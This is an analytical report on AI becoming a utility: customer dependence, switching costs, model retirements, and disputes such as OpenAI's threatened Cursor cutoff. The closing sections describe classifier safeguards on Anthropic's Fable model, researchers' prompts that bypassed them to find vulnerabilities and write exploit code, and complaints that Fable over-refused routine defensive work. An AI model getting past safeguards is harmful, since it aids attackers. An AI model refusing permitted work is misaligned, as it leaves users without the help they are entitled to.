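# AI as a Utility and the Power of Those Who Run It

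## What it means for AI to become a utility, and the argument in outline

"AI as a utility" is the idea that artificial intelligence is becoming a service that other work depends on, as factories and hospitals depend on electric power. Businesses, public agencies and armed forces already run parts of their work on AI models owned by a small number of companies. Lawyers, philosophers and the companies' own executives disagree about how much power this gives the companies, and about whether the law should treat them as it has treated railroads and telephone networks.

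In Nevada, a state employee called a referee hears appeals of decisions on unemployment benefits and writes the rulings. In 2026 the state's employment agency prepared to have an AI tool run by Google draft these rulings. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool goes through the evidence from the hearing, checks state law and can draft a ruling in five minutes. The referee then takes 10 to 30 minutes to review the draft and must approve the ruling before it goes out.

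That draft depends on several layers, the stages of supply behind an AI service. Staff use the top layer, the application. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Nevada's application is designed to retrieve passages from a database of unemployment law and past appeals and send them to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many products and services are built. The state reaches that model through Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, so the computing happens on Google's machines. The chips in those machines are the layer below the cloud.

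Utah's unemployment office uses Google's Gemini model through another company, the consulting firm Novatio Solutions. The firm's assistant questions claimants and prepares summaries, timelines and legal points for the officials who decide. *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), the seller's own press release, says the firm trained the state's technical staff to manage the system and develop it further. This training leaves Utah with some control over the application.

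It has much less control over the layers underneath. An application company could, unless its contract forbids this, reword the questions that claimants answer or change what a summary puts first. Google can withdraw the model itself. Google Cloud's *Model versions* explains that the company permanently deactivates a version after its retirement date, and that a program still calling that version will typically get an error. Google also changes these dates. On April 2, 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* announced a new retirement date, October 16, for three models of the Gemini 2.5 family. The 2025 edition of *Model versions* describes an "auto-updated alias", a name that always points to the latest stable version, which customers could use to avoid such errors. An office that uses one can be switched to a different model without anyone there changing the code. An office that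 prefers a fixed version keeps it until Google retires it. Google also checks customers' use of its generative AI services against its own use policies, and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes the process.

Contracts narrow this freedom. Nevada's data must stay in the continental United States, the state controls the encryption keys, and Google may not use confidential data from the appeals for other purposes. The tool must also make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. These terms cover data and accuracy. A customer with enough bargaining power might also get a say over changes to the model if it thought to ask.

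### A metered service and a legal status

The same model can serve a benefits office, a law firm and an army because AI is a general-purpose technology. Economists use the term for a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and whose benefits come largely from the new products and ways of working that its users build around it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. People compare such technologies to utilities, but the word "utility" has two meanings, and switching between them causes much confusion.

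In the first sense, a utility is a service that people buy by the unit, without thinking much about where it comes from. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described AI this way on March 11, 2026, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington. He foresaw a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and customers buy it from OpenAI on a meter. (Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* points out that his interviewer sits on OpenAI's board.) The meter would count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and produces. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he also explains why he wants a great deal of computing capacity. If it runs short, he said, either the price rises and AI goes to the rich, or society allots it by central planning, which he thinks almost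 always goes badly.

The second meaning is legal. A public utility is a business whose service others need for their own activities, so the law gives it special duties. In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) counts railroads, the telegraph, pipelines, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses among the industries that American law has governed this way. Its aims include reliable service, fair treatment of similar customers, and access for everyone. The law was also used to promote building, such as extending a network across a whole territory, so government did more than restrain business.

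A company can charge by the meter without owing anyone these things. Altman's remark was about how OpenAI will charge, and Sitaraman opens with it before turning to a utility's duties. Altman went part of the way toward those duties at the BlackRock event, where he said that decisions about a technology this important "do not belong to the handful of companies" developing it, that firms like his were taking on a critical-infrastructure role, and that society should agree on the rules through the democratic process. By October he was asking regulators for a "lighter touch" and saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits, in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a democracy may choose light rules, but comparing AI to a metered service doesn't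 settle whether it should choose those or a utility's duties.

### Where the comparison with electricity fails

The comparison with electricity holds up fairly well for the physical plant. Data centres are expensive, OpenAI has to commit money to them long before the revenue arrives, and most customers want the service as a means to something else. The comparison is weaker for the product. One kilowatt-hour is as good as another, and a power company has no influence on the decisions of a court it supplies. A model's output consists of words and judgments, which are shaped by its developer's choices about which texts to train it on, which requests it should refuse, and how cautious it should be when a rule is unclear. A power supply could not cause the kind of errors found in tests of Nevada's tool, which at times cited the wrong state law and failed to take in all the documents from a hearing.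 The agency's director says that both problems have been fixed.

Altman explained that tokens may come from a larger or smaller model, with more or less reasoning behind them, and that the price varies accordingly. The product he describes is far from uniform, so a meter that counts tokens measures quantity but gives little indication of quality. Two offices could buy the same number of tokens and give their claimants very different service.

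So rules designed for electricity would miss part of what matters. A regulator could set the price and guarantee the connection, yet still not know why a model interprets an ambiguous statute against the claimant. Utility law may still be useful, even if electricity regulation shouldn't be copied, because the legal category was never limited to uniform goods. Sitaraman's list of regulated industries includes broadcasting, banking and insurance. Broadcasters choose content, and banks and insurers judge their customers, so they resemble a model operator more than a power company does.

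### Five premises

Here, "operator" means a company that controls an AI model, or the computing service it runs on, and sets the terms on which others use it. The case for putting operators under public rules is as follows.

1. Institutions come to depend on AI services: they would lose a good deal by going without a supplier or replacing it.
2. A few operators run those services.
3. These operators have wide discretion over who gets access and how the models behave. They can decide such matters without having to justify the decision to those it affects.
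4. The people affected can barely contest what the operators decide.
5. Power of that kind needs public justification and public control, whatever the character of those who hold it.

Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, makes the argument briefly in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026). He writes that as AI becomes embedded in finance, health care, education and public administration, the firms that control the models and the computing acquire "quasi-governance roles", because their decisions about design, access and pricing have consequences far beyond their customers. He thinks the usual comparison with the steam engine is too simple, because earlier technologies mainly changed how economies produce things, whereas AI is also changing who sets the rules.

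The claim about dependence is partly a forecast. Altman expects that the head of a large company or a country will one day be unable to do the job without heavy use of AI. In an article summarised in Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, Emanuele Rossi argues that states already rely on capabilities they often neither develop nor own. Nevada's experience is less clear-cut. The same agency dropped a plan to use AI for invoices when the promised benefits did not appear, so in 2026 it could still abandon a product. State senator Skip Daly worries about what comes later: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

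Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). The benefits offices are a small example of this concentration. Indiana's workforce agency built its tool for rewriting unemployment documents on Google's Gemini, according to WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents*. Utah's assistant uses the same model, and Nevada also chose Google. Three offices are too few to establish Google's market share, and other agencies may have chosen differently.

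An operator exercises much of its discretion through the programming interface, which applications use to send requests to a model. The Brookings commentary argues that whoever controls this interface controls what the applications can do and how they develop. Its example is OpenAI's change to the interface for an older model, GPT-3.5, which left hundreds of applications facing a costly migration. OpenAI need not have intended any harm, but the developers had no part in the decision.

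The premise about contesting decisions needs qualifying, because a claimant in Nevada has some recourse. She gets a hearing, a referee must approve the ruling, and the agency's director says he wants accuracy partly because these cases could end up in court. But the state does not require her consent to use the tool. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll adds that she cannot opt out and may never learn that the tool was involved. She can also challenge only the state's decisions. She has no contract with Google and no obvious place to ask why it replaced the model between her hearing and her neighbour's. State senator Dina Neal asked about the contract, "where does the Nevada citizen fit inside of that relationship?"

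The last premise is a moral claim that market data can't settle. It makes the overall argument structural, meaning that it attributes the danger to how power is arranged rather than to the motives of those who hold it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, reasons this way in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. She argues that AI companies should have to meet public terms before they do business, as banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already do. Requiring a bank to have a licence doesn't imply that its bankers are untrustworthy. The columnist in the Los Angeles Times focuses more on individuals, asking whether anyone would leave such decisions to "the Sam Altmans of the world". A reader who trusts Altman can dismiss that objection, but the structural argument would apply even if OpenAI's leader were entirely trustworthy.

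### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Antimonopoly lawyers such as Khan and Sitaraman draw on the history of railroads and banks, and worry about companies that control a bottleneck. Political philosophers ask what gives anyone the right to decide for others. One of them, Seth Lazar, writes about "intermediary power", the power of a system that stands between people and shapes how they deal with one another. Some AI safety researchers fear instead that very capable AI will let a small group act without the many people whose cooperation it would once have needed.

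Those who see the AI market as competitive deny that customers are stuck with their suppliers. Some of Altman's remarks at the BlackRock event support their view. He expects the scientific principles behind the models to become common knowledge, simple enough to "fit on a T-shirt", and he claimed that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold since OpenAI's first reasoning model, some sixteen months earlier. He also said that China leads in open-source models. If capable models become cheap and widely available, an operator that treats its customers badly should lose them. The Brookings commentary accepts that open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance, but finds that closed models still have most of the usage and nearly all of the revenue, and attributes this to switching costs. That may be right, but habit or a real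 difference in quality would produce the same figures. The dispute depends on what it actually costs a customer to leave a supplier, which list prices don't show.

Others fear the state more than the companies, and events in 2026 gave them reason to. That June, Anthropic had to take its newest Claude models offline after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation. The plan Khan praised, Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for public charters, will hardly reassure people troubled by that episode, because it includes a shutdown switch under government control. The proposal is still a framework, not an introduced bill (Broadband Breakfast,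 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart argue instead that officials improvised because Congress had given them no proper law, and that the remedy is a statute and an expert agency to enforce it. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether the statute would bind officials as firmly as it binds the companies, since the fifth premise applies to governments too.

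## Dependence: when an institution cannot change its AI supplier

An operator's power over a customer depends on what the customer would lose by leaving. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that saying a person or group has power is empty until one adds over whom, because power is not a personal trait. He expressed his theory as an equation, Pab = Dba, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

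B's dependence on A grows with how much B cares about the goals that A helps it reach, and shrinks as B becomes able to reach them some other way. It shrinks less if the alternative is expensive or inconvenient. For example, a second job offer makes an employee less dependent on her employer if taking it wouldn't mean a much longer commute.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. An operator's power may therefore go unnoticed until it demands something the customer would rather refuse. The demand need not concern the service itself. An agency that can't do without a model might have to accept a higher fee, or a clause that lets the supplier make wider use of its data.

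The supplier also depends on the institution. If Nevada's employment agency dropped Google's tool, Google would lose a fee, but the agency could lose its means of keeping up with appeals if its referees had come to rely on the tool. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the stronger side's "power advantage".

Dependence is different from heavy use. A marketing firm may send a model millions of requests a day and be able to replace it over a weekend, while a benefits office that uses one for a single step, a few hundred times a week, may be unable to issue rulings without it. Dependence is also different from market share, which describes a supplier's position among all customers. A company with a tenth of the market can be very hard to replace for an agency that built its procedures around the product. A high market share matters when it means there are few other suppliers.

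### What leaving costs

Leaving a supplier takes money and time and disrupts work, for several reasons. One is that the new model has to be tested. Nevada's contract sets an accuracy target, and one model's good result is little evidence of how the next will do. Two models with the same average score can fail on different cases, so the agency would have to check the new one against its own appeals. It would probably also have to rewrite its instructions, because wording that works for one model often works less well for another.

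Integration, the work of connecting a model to other software, takes much more work for some applications than for others. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An application that only sends text to a model needed a median of six new lines of code. One that retrieves documents first, as Nevada's does, needed 155. Applications whose developers had trained the model further on their own data needed nearly 700, because that training doesn't carry over to a new model. Most of these projects moved to a newer model from the same company, so changing companies could well take more work.

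Stored data also makes it harder to switch providers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists among the obstacles conversation histories that are hard to move, along with the permissions, passwords and software links that a customer sets up around a model. Moving the text itself costs little. Providers keep a processed copy, or cache, of text they have recently read and charge much less to use it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared two providers using a history of 200,000 tokens, about as long as a big novel. The new provider's first reading cost some 26 times what the old one charged for its cached copy, but the customer loses the cache only once and then builds up another. The first reading also cost 44% less than having the old provider read the text afresh.

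Staff are harder to move to a new system. They learn which mistakes a system tends to make and when to distrust it, and some of that knowledge is useless with another. They may also forget how to do the work unaided. If referees stop drafting rulings, the experienced ones get out of practice and new ones never learn. This loss of skill hardly affects how difficult it is to change suppliers, but it makes giving up AI altogether harder.

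Some customers also need official approval before they can switch. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public administrations require documented handling of data, records they can audit, and a supplier they can hold liable. An armed force may also need security clearance for the software and for the people who maintain it. A rival isn't a real alternative until it has that clearance, however good its model is, and spending more money may not speed up the process much.

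### An illustrative case

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency pays its AI supplier $1 million a year. A rival offers equal quality at the same price, but switching would cost a one-time $3 million for testing, new software and retraining. Over its three-year planning period, the agency would pay $6 million if it switched, including $3 million in fees. If it stayed, it would pay three times its current supplier's annual fee. The supplier can therefore raise that fee to about $2 million before switching becomes cheaper.

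The ceiling on the annual fee is the rival's annual fee plus the switching cost spread evenly over the years in the plan. An agency that plans only one year ahead would pay up to 4 million, while one that plans ten years ahead would leave at anything above 1.3 million. Public bodies that budget one year at a time are therefore more exposed to high fees than their size suggests.

If there is no rival, the agency can only compare the fee with the cost of doing the work without AI. If that cost is 8 million a year, mostly in salaries, the supplier can now charge up to 8 million, although neither the service nor the supplier has changed. The limit rises further if the agency's staff can no longer do the work, because the agency would have to hire and train people who can.

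This arithmetic omits several factors. The rival might pay for part of the move to win the customer, and a contract can hold the present supplier's fee down until renewal. But leaving the rival later would also cost money, so the agency can rely on the rival's low price only as far as the contract guarantees it. The present supplier could also exploit its position in ways other than price, such as by providing slower service. And the agency's accounts don't include the losses of claimants who wait longer for a ruling while the agency changes systems.

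### How often customers move

Exit costs are hard to observe directly, so researchers look at what customers do. Much of the data comes from routing services, which give customers a single connection to many companies' models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied one such service, OpenRouter, from May to September 2025. Closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters, accounted for about 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average but scored only about 10% better on benchmarks. Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to the open model in such cases.

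Nagle and Yue are more cautious about the cause than Brookings, which relies on their figures. They say that switching costs, brand loyalty or reluctance to use foreign models could each explain the pattern, but that they can't separate these causes. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models. This makes the 80% figure more striking. The technical cost of switching is a less likely explanation, however, because OpenRouter is designed to make models easy to swap.

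The usage figure is now out of date. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy writing in a personal capacity, estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. The volume going to these models nearly tripled over the same months, but most of the growth in tokens went to other models.

Spending has shifted much less. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports July traffic from the web-hosting company Vercel, which also runs a routing service. Four companies with open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens but received 8.6% of the spending at list prices, while Anthropic handled 30% and received 65%. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models reached a record 62% of Vercel's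 tokens on August 22. In June, though, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had been running such a model in production. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that more than half of the use of open models was for role-play and storytelling, so token counts are a poor guide to what a bank or a benefits office relies on.

Some customers change models often. Between June and July 2026, three in five of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), which covers mid-August to mid-November, lists no model used by more than 19% of teams. But these figures are for models, not companies. Together, the five Anthropic models on the list were the main models of about 24% of teams. Individuals also spread their use. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active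 users of chat assistants used at least two. However, the sample leaned toward people comfortable with technology, and using a second chat assistant requires no integration.

The pattern was very different in Kim's projects, which programmers had built around a particular model. Among the changes that named a new model, only 8% switched to another provider and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Roughly seven in ten stayed with the company that had just retired their model. Programmers whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. This could be because switching providers is difficult or expensive, or because the same company offered a satisfactory replacement and editing one name in the code is the easiest repair.

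Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the old model's shutdown date, with a typical delay of 39 days. Some of the projects were no longer in active use, but others were failing in public, and one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Longer notice seems to help. After OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, 13% of the moves came late, compared with 89% after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days. The OpenAI change also required a larger rewrite, which may have encouraged planning. Projects that could already route requests to several providers needed smaller repairs but didn't make them sooner. These are open-source projects, many of them small, and a state agency may be better organised. Even so, having arranged a second supplier is weak evidence that an institution could change quickly.

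### The case that customers are free to leave

Those who doubt that customers are captive can point out that the market has many suppliers and none leads for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that the gap between American and Chinese models has almost closed, so companies increasingly compete on cost and reliability. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months, and that lag was shrinking. In July 2026, 81% of Vercel's tokens ran on models that the service hadn't offered six months earlier. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, its high-volume workloads use an average of more than 30 models.

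Businesses do leave when the savings are large enough. Taboga cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes larger companies considering foreign models too. AI itself may also be making it easier to leave, since 43% of the code changes in Kim's sample listed an AI coding assistant as co-author. On this view, a supplier that doubled its fee to exploit one agency would deter many others from buying, and customers stay because the product is worth the price.

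This is strong evidence that not every customer is stuck, but weaker evidence about prices in general. The average price per token on Vercel fell by 13.6% in July 2026 because customers moved to cheaper models. If they had kept using the same mix of models as in June, it would have stayed about flat, so a customer tied to a single model would have seen little of the fall.

Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of all other companies' tokens. Vercel, which has a routing service to promote, says its customers can change models by editing one line, "so nothing locks a customer in". If Vercel is right, lock-in has little to do with the premium, and these customers pay it because they don't think a cheaper model can do the job. But in Emerson's terms they still depend on Anthropic, because they care about the result and can't get it as well elsewhere. Anthropic's hold on them will weaken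 if another company takes the lead, but a customer that always needs the best available model will still have only a few companies to choose from.

### What open-weight models change

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In the polemical preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that such models suit governments best. A government that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, and no vendor can take it away by changing a policy or going bankrupt.

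That is right as far as the model goes. A benefits office with its own copy would not have to worry about the supplier retiring the model. It could keep the same version for years, so that a claimant and her neighbour got the same model, and could test it once and rely on the results. For an institution that mainly needs consistency, this may matter more than a better benchmark score.

Taboga points out that running an open model takes specialised chips, machine-learning staff, and systems for testing and monitoring, which only a minority of those who buy AI services have. The best open models are also large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third on a widely used index of model performance, but it ran at less than half the speed of the two models above it, and its price was closer to theirs than to that of cheaper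 open models. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers.

Most users of open models therefore rent them from a host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) measured such services in late 2025 and found that speed, reliability, price and the length of text they could handle varied over time and between hosts. Being able to choose among hosts is a real gain over having one supplier, but a customer still has to test the host as well as the model. Many hosts also depend on rented machines, and because there are so few large cloud companies, an office that replaces a closed model with an open one may remain a customer of the same company.

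The layers create different kinds of dependence. A cloud company can stop a service at once, while a chip maker can refuse the next order but the chips already in the agency's own building keep working. An agency that owns the machines as well as the weights can therefore keep running its system after losing a supplier, perhaps for several years, but few local agencies could justify the cost.

Access to future releases is a slower problem. A downloaded model contains nothing about events after its training. The agency can give it new statutes, but can't make it as capable as its successors. Developers decide whether to release those successors openly. Taboga stresses that companies train open models at great expense and publish them for strategic reasons, so nothing obliges them to publish the next one. An agency can ignore this if it is content with the model it has, but an institution that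 competes with others, as armies and banks do, can't.

### Countries that rent their AI

Whole countries can be in the agency's position. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, a conceptual article without data, Herrera (2026) says a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their activities around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. Countries outside the leading group, such as Spain and Chile, may adopt AI widely without controlling the money, machines or technical knowledge behind it.

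Institutions that cannot change their AI supplier are exposed to governments as well as companies. The Economist argued in a July 2026 editorial that America and China will restrict access to their models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. It quoted Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral AI, on what would happen if America cut a country off: "Are your factories going to still run?" Mensch has a commercial interest in the question because he sells a European alternative, but America's export controls had already interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models in June.

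Emerson's theory suggests four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. It can want the service less, find other sources, become more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives. Few governments are considering using less AI. The Economist concentrates on other sources. It thinks a state-backed attempt to match America's best models would fail, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It recommends local data centres, which would let a country switch to open-weight models in an emergency.

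Such insurance takes time to build. The average wait to connect a new data centre to the electricity grid is three years in Britain and India, three and a half in Germany and South Korea, and two in America. It also protects only against certain suppliers. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Taboga notes that China's laws require its companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A country that runs these models on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to the developer, but it would still depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

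The Economist also suggests making the stronger side need its customers more. A country that becomes a big customer of American companies gives them a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. But buying more also makes the country more dependent. A company with customers everywhere can bear losing one country's business more easily than that country can bear losing the service, unless several countries bargain together.

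A few countries have something that the AI powers can't easily replace. Taiwan makes advanced chips, the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines are essential to making them, and South Korea produces memory. These countries and the AI powers depend on each other, which gives them bargaining power, although The Economist doubts that even they could build a fully independent AI industry. A country with neither such an asset nor its own data centres is closer to the position of the agency that has no rival supplier. A foreign government could demand concessions worth almost as much as the country would lose by doing without AI, and that loss grows as more of its factories and ministries reorganise their work around the service.

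## Control over access: who is served, at what price and for which uses

An operator can cause problems for a customer that depends on its model without changing the model. It can refuse to sell, raise the price, forbid a particular use, suspend the service or retire the version the customer built its work around. Operators make most of these decisions for ordinary commercial or technical reasons, and many customers hardly notice. But two such decisions became public disputes in 2026. OpenAI told the new owner of a popular programming tool that it would stop supplying the tool with models. Anthropic switched off its newest models three days after releasing them, because the US government had ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them.

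### Retirement, price and rationing

On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its programming interface on December 11. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers, describes six months as OpenAI's usual notice for generally available models. OpenAI sets the date, and customers who need more time can only ask for it. After December 11, a program that still calls GPT-5 gets an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day.

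TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) shows that companies retire models in different ways. Anthropic publishes only the earliest possible retirement date for several of its models. Amazon and Google Cloud set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so how much notice a customer gets depends partly on where it buys access. Google was due to start redirecting requests for two Gemini 2.5 models on its developer interface to newer models automatically from December 1. After such a switch, an application keeps working, but its answers, speed and cost change. If requests failed instead, a benefits office that relied on the model would have to stop work until someone fixed the error. An automatic replacement might change how the office treats claimants, and staff could easily miss the change unless one of them reads Google's notices.

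Retiring a model can also raise the price. GPT-5 mini, a cheap model suited to high-volume work such as sorting documents, cost $0.25 per million tokens of input and $2 per million of output. The replacement that OpenAI recommends, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5. For an office that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 100 million back, the monthly bill would go from $450 to $1,500. The office could avoid the increase by choosing the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which would cost $150 a month, if Luna were good enough, but it would have to run its tests again with either model.

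When computing power is short, the operator also decides who gets it. Altman named two possibilities, a higher price and central planning by society, but operators use both methods themselves. When Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back on sale on July 1, 2026, most paying subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance. After July 7 they had to buy credits, a change Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave no reason for the limit, although scarce computing power would explain it. Moving from an allowance to credits favours subscribers who can pay more, because the allowance is the same for everyone on a given plan.

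### Refusing a customer: OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' AI models. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, announced that it would end their contract. It proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and said it would provide no new ones before then.

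OpenAI's announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, gives distrust of the new owner as the reason. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

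Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business" and was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Programmers who wanted those models could still use them in the editor by buying access directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Most of them would therefore have been able to switch with little trouble or expense. Losing future models from the standard menu might have hurt Cursor more, since programmers could choose a competing editor that had them.

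The cutoff never happened. On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, it set no new end date. On December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The editor, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*), including Astra, the advanced model that OpenAI had mentioned in August as a reason for caution. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections for its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

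This may have been ordinary bargaining, in which OpenAI had a grievance, threatened to leave and got better terms. OpenAI may also have needed the sales. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted to keep such a popular tool as a customer while it prepared to go public. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and without the contract outsiders can't tell who conceded what.

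OpenAI also had a commercial motive for the original refusal, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. The market research firm IDC wrote in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. When a supplier competes with its customer, an honest reason and a self-interested one can lead to the same refusal. OpenAI did give its reason in public, which many suppliers don't do. But the developers, whom OpenAI described as the people most affected, could not make it show that the reason was sufficient or that a milder step wouldn't have worked.

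### Forbidding a use

An operator can also sell to a customer but refuse certain requests. For example, on June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity work.

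Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A trick that gets slightly past the classifiers should then unlock only requests in this margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models.

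Safeguards against misuse also affect legitimate users. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that some security professionals complained that Fable refused routine defensive work. Since July, when the classifiers block a Fable user's request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic has promised to reduce false alarms and invited researchers to report ways around the safeguards, but its announcement gives a blocked user no way to contest a particular refusal. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts at misuse. A law firm that wanted its data deleted sooner would have to choose another model.

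Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic chooses which partners can use Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Everyone else has to manage with weaker tools. One hospital could be better protected than another with equally old computer systems because Anthropic had accepted the first as a partner and never considered the second.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick hadn't barred Americans from either model, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after it began selling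 Fable. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. He says the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws it had reviewed were minor and already known.

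Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order took very little away from attackers, while customers lost a model they were using for unrelated work.

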